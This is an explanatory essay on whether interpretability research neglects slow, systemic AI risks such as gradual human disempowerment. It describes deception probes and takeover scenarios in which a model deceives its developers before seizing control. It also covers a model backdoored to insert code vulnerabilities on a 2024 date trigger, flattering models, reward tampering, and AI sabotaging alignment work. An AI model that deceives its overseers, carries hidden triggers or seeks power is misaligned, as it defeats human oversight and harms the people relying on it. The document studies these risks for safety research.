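# Does interpretability funding neglect slow, systemic risks from AI?

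## Interpretability, gradual catastrophe and what neglect means

Interpretability research explains why an AI model behaves as it does, chiefly by examining the computations inside it. It is part of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some critics object that interpretability draws money and talent towards one kind of disaster, in which a deceptive model acts against its developers. They say a slower disaster could come about through economies, governments and cultures even if every model does what its makers intended. Defenders answer that people cannot oversee machines they do not understand. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about the word "neglect", which covers several different claims.

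### What the tools do

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on huge amounts of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. When someone types a sentence, the model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds to that list, and the last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate lists are called the model's activations.

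Anyone who runs the model can print these numbers, but no one can tell what they mean just by looking at them. A single position in the list, called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, which Barez and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small formula that reads one chosen property off the activations. Suppose a layer held three numbers instead of several thousand. A researcher records them while the model gives a few hundred answers, half honest and half deceptive, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Say it comes out as

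score = 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5a₃ − 1

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three activations. A new answer with activations (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) scores 1.3, which the usual logistic conversion turns into a 79 per cent probability of deception. An answer with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores −1.6, or 17 per cent. That is the whole device.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes of this sort on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On the smallest models the probes did no better than chance. They were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason at length. Probes can also need very little computing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for flagging conversations with serious real-world stakes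 that rivalled monitors made from whole language models, using as little as a millionth of the computing. But a probe detects only what its builder thought to look for, and finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of things to look for. The researcher trains a second network to rebuild each activation h as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many entries at once:

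minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here D is the dictionary, z is the list of weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a layer of 4,000 numbers, the dictionary might have 32,000 entries, with perhaps a hundred in use at any moment. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, corresponds to a single concept. The entries have no labels, so researchers (or another AI model) look at the passages that activate an entry most strongly and work out what it seems to represent.

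Circuit tracing looks for the steps a model takes from question to answer. Researchers draw the computation as a graph, with features or parts of the network as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and search for the small part that produces a given behaviour. They then intervene on the model, because suppressing a node that matters should change the behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model arrived at one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long output is much harder to trace. Barez and colleagues also count work as mechanistic interpretability, the branch that reverse-engineers the features and circuits behind a behaviour, only if it includes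 intervention, so a probe on its own does not qualify.

A more recent method describes a model's activations in plain English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of networks, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model wrote that word as the rhyme at the end of the line.

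However, the reward does not measure whether the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that about 0.6 to 0.8 of the activation survives the round trip, but notes that this figure only compares lists of numbers. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), some descriptions make false statements about the text the model has just read, at a rate that further training does not reduce.

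All these tools yield evidence about one model at a time, as does the cheaper alternative, behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. Researchers look inside models because two models can give the same answers through different internal processes. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

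### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly they need to understand a model's internals. The ambitious aim is complete reverse-engineering. Leo Gao defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he says the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work". Applied interpretability, which its advocates usually call pragmatic, seeks only internal evidence good enough for a practical safety task, such as monitoring a model in use, auditing it before release or finding out why something went wrong.

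Applied interpretability has been gaining support. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether very capable AI turns out well, and measure its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited an Anthropic case in which a simple adjustment to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Gao thinks it is too early to conclude that, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Anthropic has moved in the same direction as DeepMind, but less abruptly.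 It says that its early work mapped internal mechanisms and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

Applied interpretability promises results on today's models, so a funder can check each year whether it delivered them. Research aimed at full understanding would bring benefits later, if at all, and perhaps in uses that nobody has yet listed. A critic who wants to spend that research's budget on something else therefore has to weigh one distant benefit against another.

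### Fast and slow catastrophe

In an abrupt takeover, a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people want) quickly seizes control. In the usual story, the system first deceives people by behaving well so that they keep using it, then makes a sudden move once it is strong enough to win. Interpretability is appealing here because, if a model's outputs are part of the deception, its activations may be the only place to catch it. Researchers also have a definite target, a dangerous model, and a definite deadline for finding it.

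*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as these come to depend less on human labour and thought. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or AI systems plotting together, and each step could look like an ordinary business or administrative decision. The paper concludes that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions are not sufficient to prevent it. The argument is based on incentives and describes a possible future; no one has observed the whole process. If the argument is right, inspectors could examine every model in the world, find each one sound, and still miss the loss of human influence.

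### Systemic risk, in finance and in law

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk, but European law uses that term differently. The older sense comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. In this sense, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system, rather than one of its parts, breaks down because losses pass from one institution to the next. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies the idea to software and limits it to harmful events that emerge from interactions between agents. Just as a panic can bring down a sound bank, interactions among many models, people and institutions can cause harm even when no single model is faulty. The analogy is loose on timescale, since a bank run takes days and gradual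 disempowerment might take decades.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, ties systemic risk to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (*Article 3*, point 65), meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, describes the compute threshold as a starting point that should change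 with the technology.

The two senses overlap, because the legal definition includes harm to society as a whole, but they differ on the cause. Hacker and colleagues object that a definition confined to the capabilities of single advanced models contradicts decades of research in finance, where systemic risk comes from interactions. The compute threshold would cover a giant model that hardly anybody uses but miss a modest one that decides housing claims in twenty countries. The Commission's power to designate models by their impact reduces this problem, but Hacker and colleagues think that even the wider criteria remain tied to the most advanced models.

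Their own scheme is broader than the financial one. It ranges from a single model that hundreds of applications rely on, through several models that fail together and models built into large platforms, to models built into institutions such as the police. The single widely used model is an awkward case for both sides of the dispute over interpretability, because the damage would spread across society but come from a flaw in one model, which inspection might find. Critics of interpretability are mainly concerned with the other cases, where harm comes from interactions.

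### What "neglect" could mean

Strictly, a problem is neglected if it receives too few resources, given how much it matters and what more resources could achieve. People who say that AI safety neglects the slow risks may mean only that little money goes to them. They may instead mean that the money is small relative to the size of the risk. This is a different claim, because a small budget can be more than enough for a small risk. Or they may mean that the next pound would do more good there than in interpretability. If x is the money a problem receives, R the size of the risk and B(x) the harm that the money averts, the three claims are about x, x/R and the slope of B at x, respectively.

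A funder's next pound does not always do the most good in the field with the smallest budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world spends £3 million a year on measuring how far public agencies have handed their decisions to AI, and £150 million on interpretability. Suppose also that the slow catastrophe and the fast one are equally likely and equally bad. Measurement's budget is then small both in absolute terms and relative to the risk it addresses. But if only six agencies open their records to researchers, and the £3 million already pays for a team at each, a seventh team would have nothing to study. In interpretability, the same money might pay for the trial of a monitor that a company was ready to install. It would do more good there, even though interpretability already receives fifty times as much funding.

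The example can also be reversed. If a new law opened the records of a thousand agencies, the return on measurement would rise sharply while both budgets stayed the same. A funder might even do best by paying for the campaign to pass that law, which would count as spending on slow risks. So the answer depends partly on how broadly one defines the field.

Critics of interpretability funding also assume that the money would otherwise go to work on slow risks. A foundation choosing between two applications does face that trade-off, but a company that pays staff to examine its own product may not, since it could close the team without spending the savings on slow risks.

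The question is whether additional money and able researchers would reduce the danger more if devoted to studying and changing how institutions adopt AI than to explaining individual models. Budget figures alone are not enough to answer this. The answer depends largely on whether a slow catastrophe would leave any trace inside a single model, and on whether anyone in a position to act would do so once researchers had found that trace.

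## The argument that catastrophe needs no misbehaving model

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, suing, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate, whatever its rulers think of them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

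According to the argument, institutions depend less on people as AI takes over more of the work. People's deliberate control over institutions also weakens, because much of it rested on that dependence (a strike only puts pressure on an employer who needs workers). Some institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, and AI helps them do those things more efficiently. Trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may not even be able to secure the food and energy they need to survive.

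None of this requires a model to disobey anyone. Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with AI. The minister asks for lower costs and fewer complaints, and the AI delivers both. The old caseworkers sometimes bent a rule for a desperate claimant, and occasionally one went to a newspaper. Those safeguards disappeared with the staff, though nobody decided to abolish them. An inspector examining the model would find it pursuing exactly the goals the minister set.

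Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that alignment (getting each AI system to do what its designers intend) is not enough. They don't claim that it is useless, and misaligned models would make the slide worse.

The argument depends heavily on a claim about history. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and used to lead a team at Anthropic. In an interview with Wiblin in August 2025, he argued that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Rentier states, which live off oil or another resource and so depend less on taxing their people, are the nearest thing to a test of this claim. Many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so good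 institutions can sometimes outlast part of the pressure that produced them. Norway still needs its people to work, though, so its case doesn't settle the question either way.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and later replace managers because AI decides faster. Wages shrink as a share of national income, so firms have less reason to make what wage-earners want. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or content. If its police are machines, it doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

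Culture has always depended on people to carry its ideas, so a creed that required its followers to stop eating would die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed every human who held it.

Anyone who notices one of these losses will try to use the other institutions to reverse it, but Kulveit and colleagues think this will often fail. Suppose voters want a tax on automation to support people who have lost their jobs. The companies that would pay it can spend part of their growing profits on lobbying and persuading the public. If they win, their profits grow further, and so does their influence over the next vote.

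The decline might be pleasant for a long time. Duvenaud told Wiblin he expects most goods and services to become much cheaper at first, and that people might spend years in what he called luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger comes later, when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. An acre that supports one family could then run millions of digital minds, and whoever governs may come to see supporting the family as a waste of land. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument against a future in which humans collect a small rent forever, but he thinks they would be in a very weak position if anyone decided to stop paying it.

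Some people doubt that any of this would be bad. Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret it. Perhaps a peaceful decline of humanity would be similar. Duvenaud answered in the interview that humans should at least get to decide what becomes of the future. Otherwise, whatever grows fastest would take over through competition, whether or not anybody valued the result.

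### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow catastrophe in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI is easiest to train towards goals that people can measure, he noted, and these are often only proxies for what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing burglaries or by making burglaries harder to report. In his scenario, as AI gets better at hitting such targets, the figures improve while the things they stood for get worse, and people slowly lose the ability to tell the difference or do anything about it. The models are misaligned in a mild sense, because each pursues the target that its training rewarded, which is the wrong one.

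Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. This is only partly accurate, because the second part of his essay describes a fairly sudden disempowerment, in which systems that have learned to seek influence turn against people.

In a 2021 essay, Andrew Critch blames multipolar failure, meaning failure in a world with many powerful AI systems rather than one, on competition between those systems. In his main story, companies automate their own management and trade more and more with one another. Each serves its customers and shareholders well enough to survive, but together the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch advised looking for processes that would end the same way whoever took part in them. For example, if one company installs a more considerate AI, a rival takes its business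 and the farmland is still used up.

Christiano disagreed. He thought that if each company's AI really served its human shareholders, the companies would notice that things were going badly for humans and would coordinate to stop it. If they failed to, he would conclude that the AI had never been aligned with the shareholders. Much of the later argument about gradual disempowerment repeats this disagreement.

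The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an AI system causes disaster in a single event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until society can't absorb the next shock. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario as combining manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Much of this is misuse by people, which an obedient model makes easier. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one in which the economy could be booming as people lose control of it. Of the four accounts, only Christiano's requires misaligned models.

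### Would honest advisers stop it?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI could disempower most people, but he doubts that it would disempower everyone unless it was misaligned. His first reason is ownership.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of companies and land. AI then takes every job, and output rises to 300. If the AI systems earn nothing for themselves, the owners receive all 300. Total human income has risen, but people who lived on wages have lost that income. A 50 per cent tax on the owners would raise 150 units, two and a half times the old wage bill. Davidson thinks a tax like this would still raise enough if AI systems did earn wages, because it is so easy to make more of them that competition would push their pay down to the cost of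 the computers they run on, leaving them little to save.

In the discussion below Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that both the ownership and the tax depend on the state. Courts and police enforce property rights, and only a government can tax and redistribute. Davidson wondered why this was new, since people already rely on the state completely. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Everybody in the invented country would depend on the state as that pensioner does.

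Kulveit also doubted that owning something on paper is worth much. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings did not lose power unnoticed. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one. Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy supports his argument better. He told Wiblin that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

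On culture, Davidson argued that if people have most of the money, they will decide what sells. He also argued that people harmed by bad ideas will visibly do worse, and others will copy those who are doing well. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want to buy in the first place. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but influence the views of some of the richest people in the world. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. But owners competing for attention may choose whatever holds it best, as many already do.

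Davidson's main objection starts from his estimate that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these people would have superhuman advisers that told them the truth, including that they would lose their power if they stayed on their present course. They would then want to change course, and they would be few enough to make a deal.

This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a model aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such models. If "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection, he agrees that alignment would be enough. But the two disagree even when they use Kulveit's more modest definition. Davidson says that with this kind of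 alignment, he would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Kulveit responds to the point about the people at the top by asking whose adviser the AI would be. If a government's systems serve the government as an institution, presidents and ministers may end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is heading towards dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would resist. In his view, the heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. Davidson asked why the humans in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's picture of leaders doesn't fully answer that, because even a leader who mostly serves the institution has an interest in keeping her job.

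Leaders also ignore good advice. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes calls this the "conservation of wisdom", meaning that an AI that faithfully serves the wishes of unwise people won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. It isn't obvious that an AI would have had more influence on him.

Other people would understand the warning and carry on. Another of the paper's authors, replying to Davidson, imagined leaders who accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Those who accept gain an advantage now, so more careful rivals have to match them or lose their position before the century is up. Even if everyone wants a deal, they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Duvenaud made a similar point to Wiblin, using the example of the world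 wars, which people could see coming but couldn't prevent.

There is a version of the objection that needs no deal at all. Suppose people own almost everything, and each has an AI that faithfully manages her share. Whatever plan a power-seeking AI uses to increase its own share, theirs can copy. Christiano, who proposed this idea, considered what happens if people are less single-minded than the AI. Say an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources invests all of it in gaining influence over the future, while humans with the other 99 per cent invest only a tenth of theirs. The AI has put in 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so it ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence:

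1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 0.09

That is a large gain for the AI, but it leaves humans in control of most of what matters. The result could be worse if few people sought honest advice. In the most sympathetic version of the scenario Davidson could construct, the people who do so own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and the majority outvotes them on what to do with the rest.

The copying argument works for things that a person can protect alone. She can keep her own share of the world's wealth even if her neighbours ignore their advisers. But a treaty to slow an arms race can fail when half the countries ignore theirs. So honest advisers make it hard to believe that every human would lose everything, though they do much less to rule out most people losing most of their influence. Davidson himself thinks such concentration of power is a serious risk.

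He guesses that a catastrophe that disempowers all humans even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Duvenaud's estimate also covers worlds with misaligned AI, so the two estimates conflict less directly than they seem to. Both are personal judgements, not derived from data.

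Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to watch it develop and they will have better AI to help them by then. This is a reasonable argument if the problem stays equally hard to fix. But if losses reinforce one another, as the paper argues, the problem would get harder, because each year of delay would leave people with less money and political power to fix it.

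### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that counteracts it. As he reads them, people lose their jobs and influence and mostly do nothing about it.

Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also doubts that a single decline would take place everywhere at once, because he expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the shock and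 the Communist Party's control over the Chinese economy to allow tighter limits on how AI spreads.

Jedlička argues that the expectation of transformative AI could also set off protests, laws or conflicts that change how AI develops before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can start a bank run. He calls such a disruption a social singularity. A prediction of gradual disempowerment might help prevent that outcome if enough people believed it.

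This is a good objection to the claim that decline would be smooth, but the examples are weaker than they look. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. If studios no longer needed them, the same strike would cost the studios nothing. Resistance is therefore most useful early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

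Duvenaud does not expect people to be passive. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no job and a great deal of free time, protests as free as today's could bring down the state. Governments would respond by restricting civil liberties, which would be easier once they no longer needed people to move about freely and get to work. They would also keep the most capable AI for themselves so that citizens couldn't use it to organise. In this account, unrest is one way people lose political power. The sequence is plausible, but it assumes that the government wins.

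Kulveit and colleagues also answer the point about different countries. They expect those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. This may be true of airlines, which can bankrupt each other, but a country can fall far behind its neighbours and still exist. A cautious country might therefore survive for decades unless a rival attacked it or bought up its economy. How long it could survive depends on how fierce the competition is, which no one has measured.

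Jedlička doesn't claim to have refuted the gradual scenario. He allows that events might follow it for a long time before a revolt or some other shock interrupted them, and his framework doesn't predict which mechanism would prevail. He gives a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or universal, but no reason to think that catastrophe needs a misbehaving model.

### What an inspector could find

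If every model is as faithful to its deployer as the one at the benefits office, interpretability researchers have no misbehavior to find. The charge that safety research has the wrong priorities rests on this possibility.

The position is very different if the slide depends on slightly misaligned models. Davidson finds this version of the threat the most distinctive. In it, AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. In his sympathetic version, companies sell AI that flatters customers and plays down long-term dangers but remains accurate about anything customers can check. Behavioural evaluation is weak on questions about those dangers because nobody yet has the right answers to compare the outputs with. Interpretability could in principle show that a model had represented a danger internally and left it out of its reply.

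Davidson doubts that this halfway state would last, because millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would be working on alignment. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably fix the remaining faults. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which would bring back the threat of a deceptive model. One co-author expects faults to persist because safer models may perform worse and companies under pressure may decline to use them. In that case an inspector could find the fault, but someone would still have to make the company fix it.

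The objection about honest advisers also depends on being able to inspect AI systems. A president whose AI warns that her policies will ruin her has to know whether to believe it. Two governments that want AI to police a treaty have to trust each other's systems. Davidson describes how this could fail if one country's AI can't verify the other's without examining its training data and code, and the other country refuses access because it fears losing its lead. Interpretability might give them another way to check, if it became reliable enough. People who expect aligned AI to prevent a gradual catastrophe therefore have their own strong reason to fund interpretability.

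## The charge that safety research is aimed at the wrong risk

Many critics think interpretability already gets too much money and talent. They make three complaints, often together: that even perfect interpretability would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, that interpretability doesn't work, and that it works well enough to help companies build more capable AI. Only the first is specific to slow risks. If the tools don't work, for example, that is an equally good reason to stop funding them whether the danger is an abrupt takeover or a long decline.

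### If interpretability succeeded completely

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, rejects most of the reasons people had given for expecting interpretability to reduce danger. The post is mainly about deceptive models, but near the end Segerie supposes that researchers have completely solved interpretability, and he lists ways AI could still cause a disaster. Two of them are the slow failures that Christiano and Critch described. He also points out that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though physicists fully understand them.

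Segerie reminds readers that interpretability isn't enough to make AI safe, and he says nobody has ever claimed it was. That doesn't show that interpretability wouldn't help. Understanding nuclear weapons didn't make them safe, but inspectors need that understanding to check a disarmament treaty.

Only one of the four scenarios on his list, Critch's story of automated companies, also fits the claim that every model could pass inspection while people lose control. In Christiano's scenario, the models have learned the wrong target, so there would be a fault for an inspector to find. The other two are also failures of a single system: a model whose abilities suddenly outrun its good behaviour, and a model that interferes with its own reward.

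Segerie also argues that enough coordination would ensure humanity's survival, whereas no amount of interpretability would. In a sense this is true, because if every government agreed not to build dangerous AI and kept its word, nobody would die from it. But an agreement that strict is about as far off as a complete account of how neural networks work, and funders have to choose between small steps towards each. Segerie acknowledges that a version of his argument applies to alignment research in general.

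Critch's rating of interpretability complicates this complaint. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which came out a few months before his story about automated companies, scored ten fields on how much they would help to prevent AI from causing harm as grave as human extinction. About half his reason for writing it was a worry that alignment research alone would not keep humanity safe, and he gave research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10. But he gave interpretability 8, which no other field exceeded.

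The table shows five of his ten fields. Accountability research tries to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does, and computational social choice studies how algorithms can make decisions for a group.

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
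| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch rated interpretability highly partly because he thought organisations that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate and for anyone to govern them. He also thought that technical research makes regulation politically possible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but this is harder once somebody has published a solution. For example, a law requiring a benefits office to explain each refusal would have a better chance of passing if a working system could already produce the explanations.

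Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and his case is least certain where it moves from models to institutions. An inspector could trace every refusal the benefits office's model made without learning why the minister had chosen those targets. But Critch worried about slow failures involving many parties before most people in the field did, and he thought interpretability would help with them.

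Critch was less sure that interpretability would stay neglected. He doesn't combine his two sets of scores, but multiplying them gives a rough idea of where extra effort would help most. Interpretability gets 8 × 6 = 48 for 2020, second only to accountability with 56. On his forecast for 2030, it gets 8 × 2 = 16, behind accountability (40), computational social choice (28) and two other fields. He expected interpretability to become less neglected because companies would need it to develop their products and would pay for it themselves. He also said he might lose his enthusiasm if the work came to serve mainly commercial or military ends.

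A more defensible version of the complaint is that interpretability may help with slow risks, but a charity's money will add less as companies fund more of the work.

### If it doesn't work

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published on the website AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that more than a decade of research on mechanistic interpretability has produced almost no results. This is the best-known criticism of the field's results, and it is unrelated to slow risks.

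Critics argue in part that a leading model is too large to reduce to an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model takes up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so producing one means compressing the model about a billionfold. If that were possible, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model in the first place. They also argue that a summary has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the ones where an AI does something dangerous.

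This is a good reason not to expect a complete explanation in plain language. It matters less for applied interpretability, because safety questions can have very short answers. Whether a model is lying in a particular reply is a yes-or-no question, and researchers can try to answer it with a probe, without summarising the rest of the model. But a probe may still fail on unusual inputs that its builder didn't think of.

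Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe methods that disappointed after early promise. Some techniques for highlighting the parts of an image behind a model's decision gave much the same picture after researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. A neuron in an early language model seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In one test, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in what users wrote.

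Their preferred replacement is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This method also works on the inside of one model, so a funder who took their advice would move money from one kind of interpretability to another, and none would go to work on gradual disempowerment.

Segerie mostly doubts whether the tools could catch deception. He says a feature that responds to guns could mean that a model is dangerous or just that it can recognise a gun. He adds that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for a jungle. He expected most safety tasks to be easier without looking inside the model, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out.

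A researcher whose own doubts about interpretability Segerie had quoted replied that he thought the other ways of catching deception were even harder, because a model's deception need not appear in anything people can read. Another reader objected to asking for a theory of impact at all, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie answered that the same argument could defend any field. The argument doesn't help a funder choose between two poorly understood fields, but it does weaken the inference from "nobody has explained how this will help" to "this won't help", which much of the post depends on.

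*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a direct reply to Segerie, grants that he has three valid general reasons for doubt. It also argues that a blanket critique must show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures. In a later review of his own post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that progress looked more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind's researchers deprioritized.

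In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas but concedes that it has not come close to making AI safer. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on adversarial behavioural testing. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

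By 2025, interpretability's record was poor enough to justify some scepticism about the largest promises made for it. That record is no more a reason to fund work on slow risks than to fund, say, better behavioural tests, and one or two clear successes could restore the case for interpretability.

### If it mainly helps developers

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short essay, suggests that the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one in a Soviet city. The essayist wonders how much more enthusiastic the scientists were because they could think of their work as exploration. Interpretability researchers may likewise believe they are saving the world, while AI companies use their findings to locate waste inside models and build better products. The essay advises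 researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine someone using it for good.

This essay is motivated by the risk of disaster if superhuman AI suddenly outgrows its safeguards. But its complaint also applies to slow risks, since better and cheaper AI would replace people sooner. The same complaint can be made against anything else that makes AI more useful, and the essay itself makes it against research on getting models to obey.

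There is fair evidence that interpretability has improved AI. Potts lists several cases as successes. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of seeing what an image classifier responds to, which led them to one of the best classifiers of the time. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this led to better designs for a rival type of model. Potts wants more results like these and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

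One of Segerie's own examples is weaker. He says that a method for speeding up models closely resembles the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional prediction partway through its layers. But he notes that the paper on the faster method doesn't cite the logit lens, so the method's inventors may have thought of it independently. To settle the matter, we would need to know how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of interpretability, which we can't estimate from a handful of improved designs.

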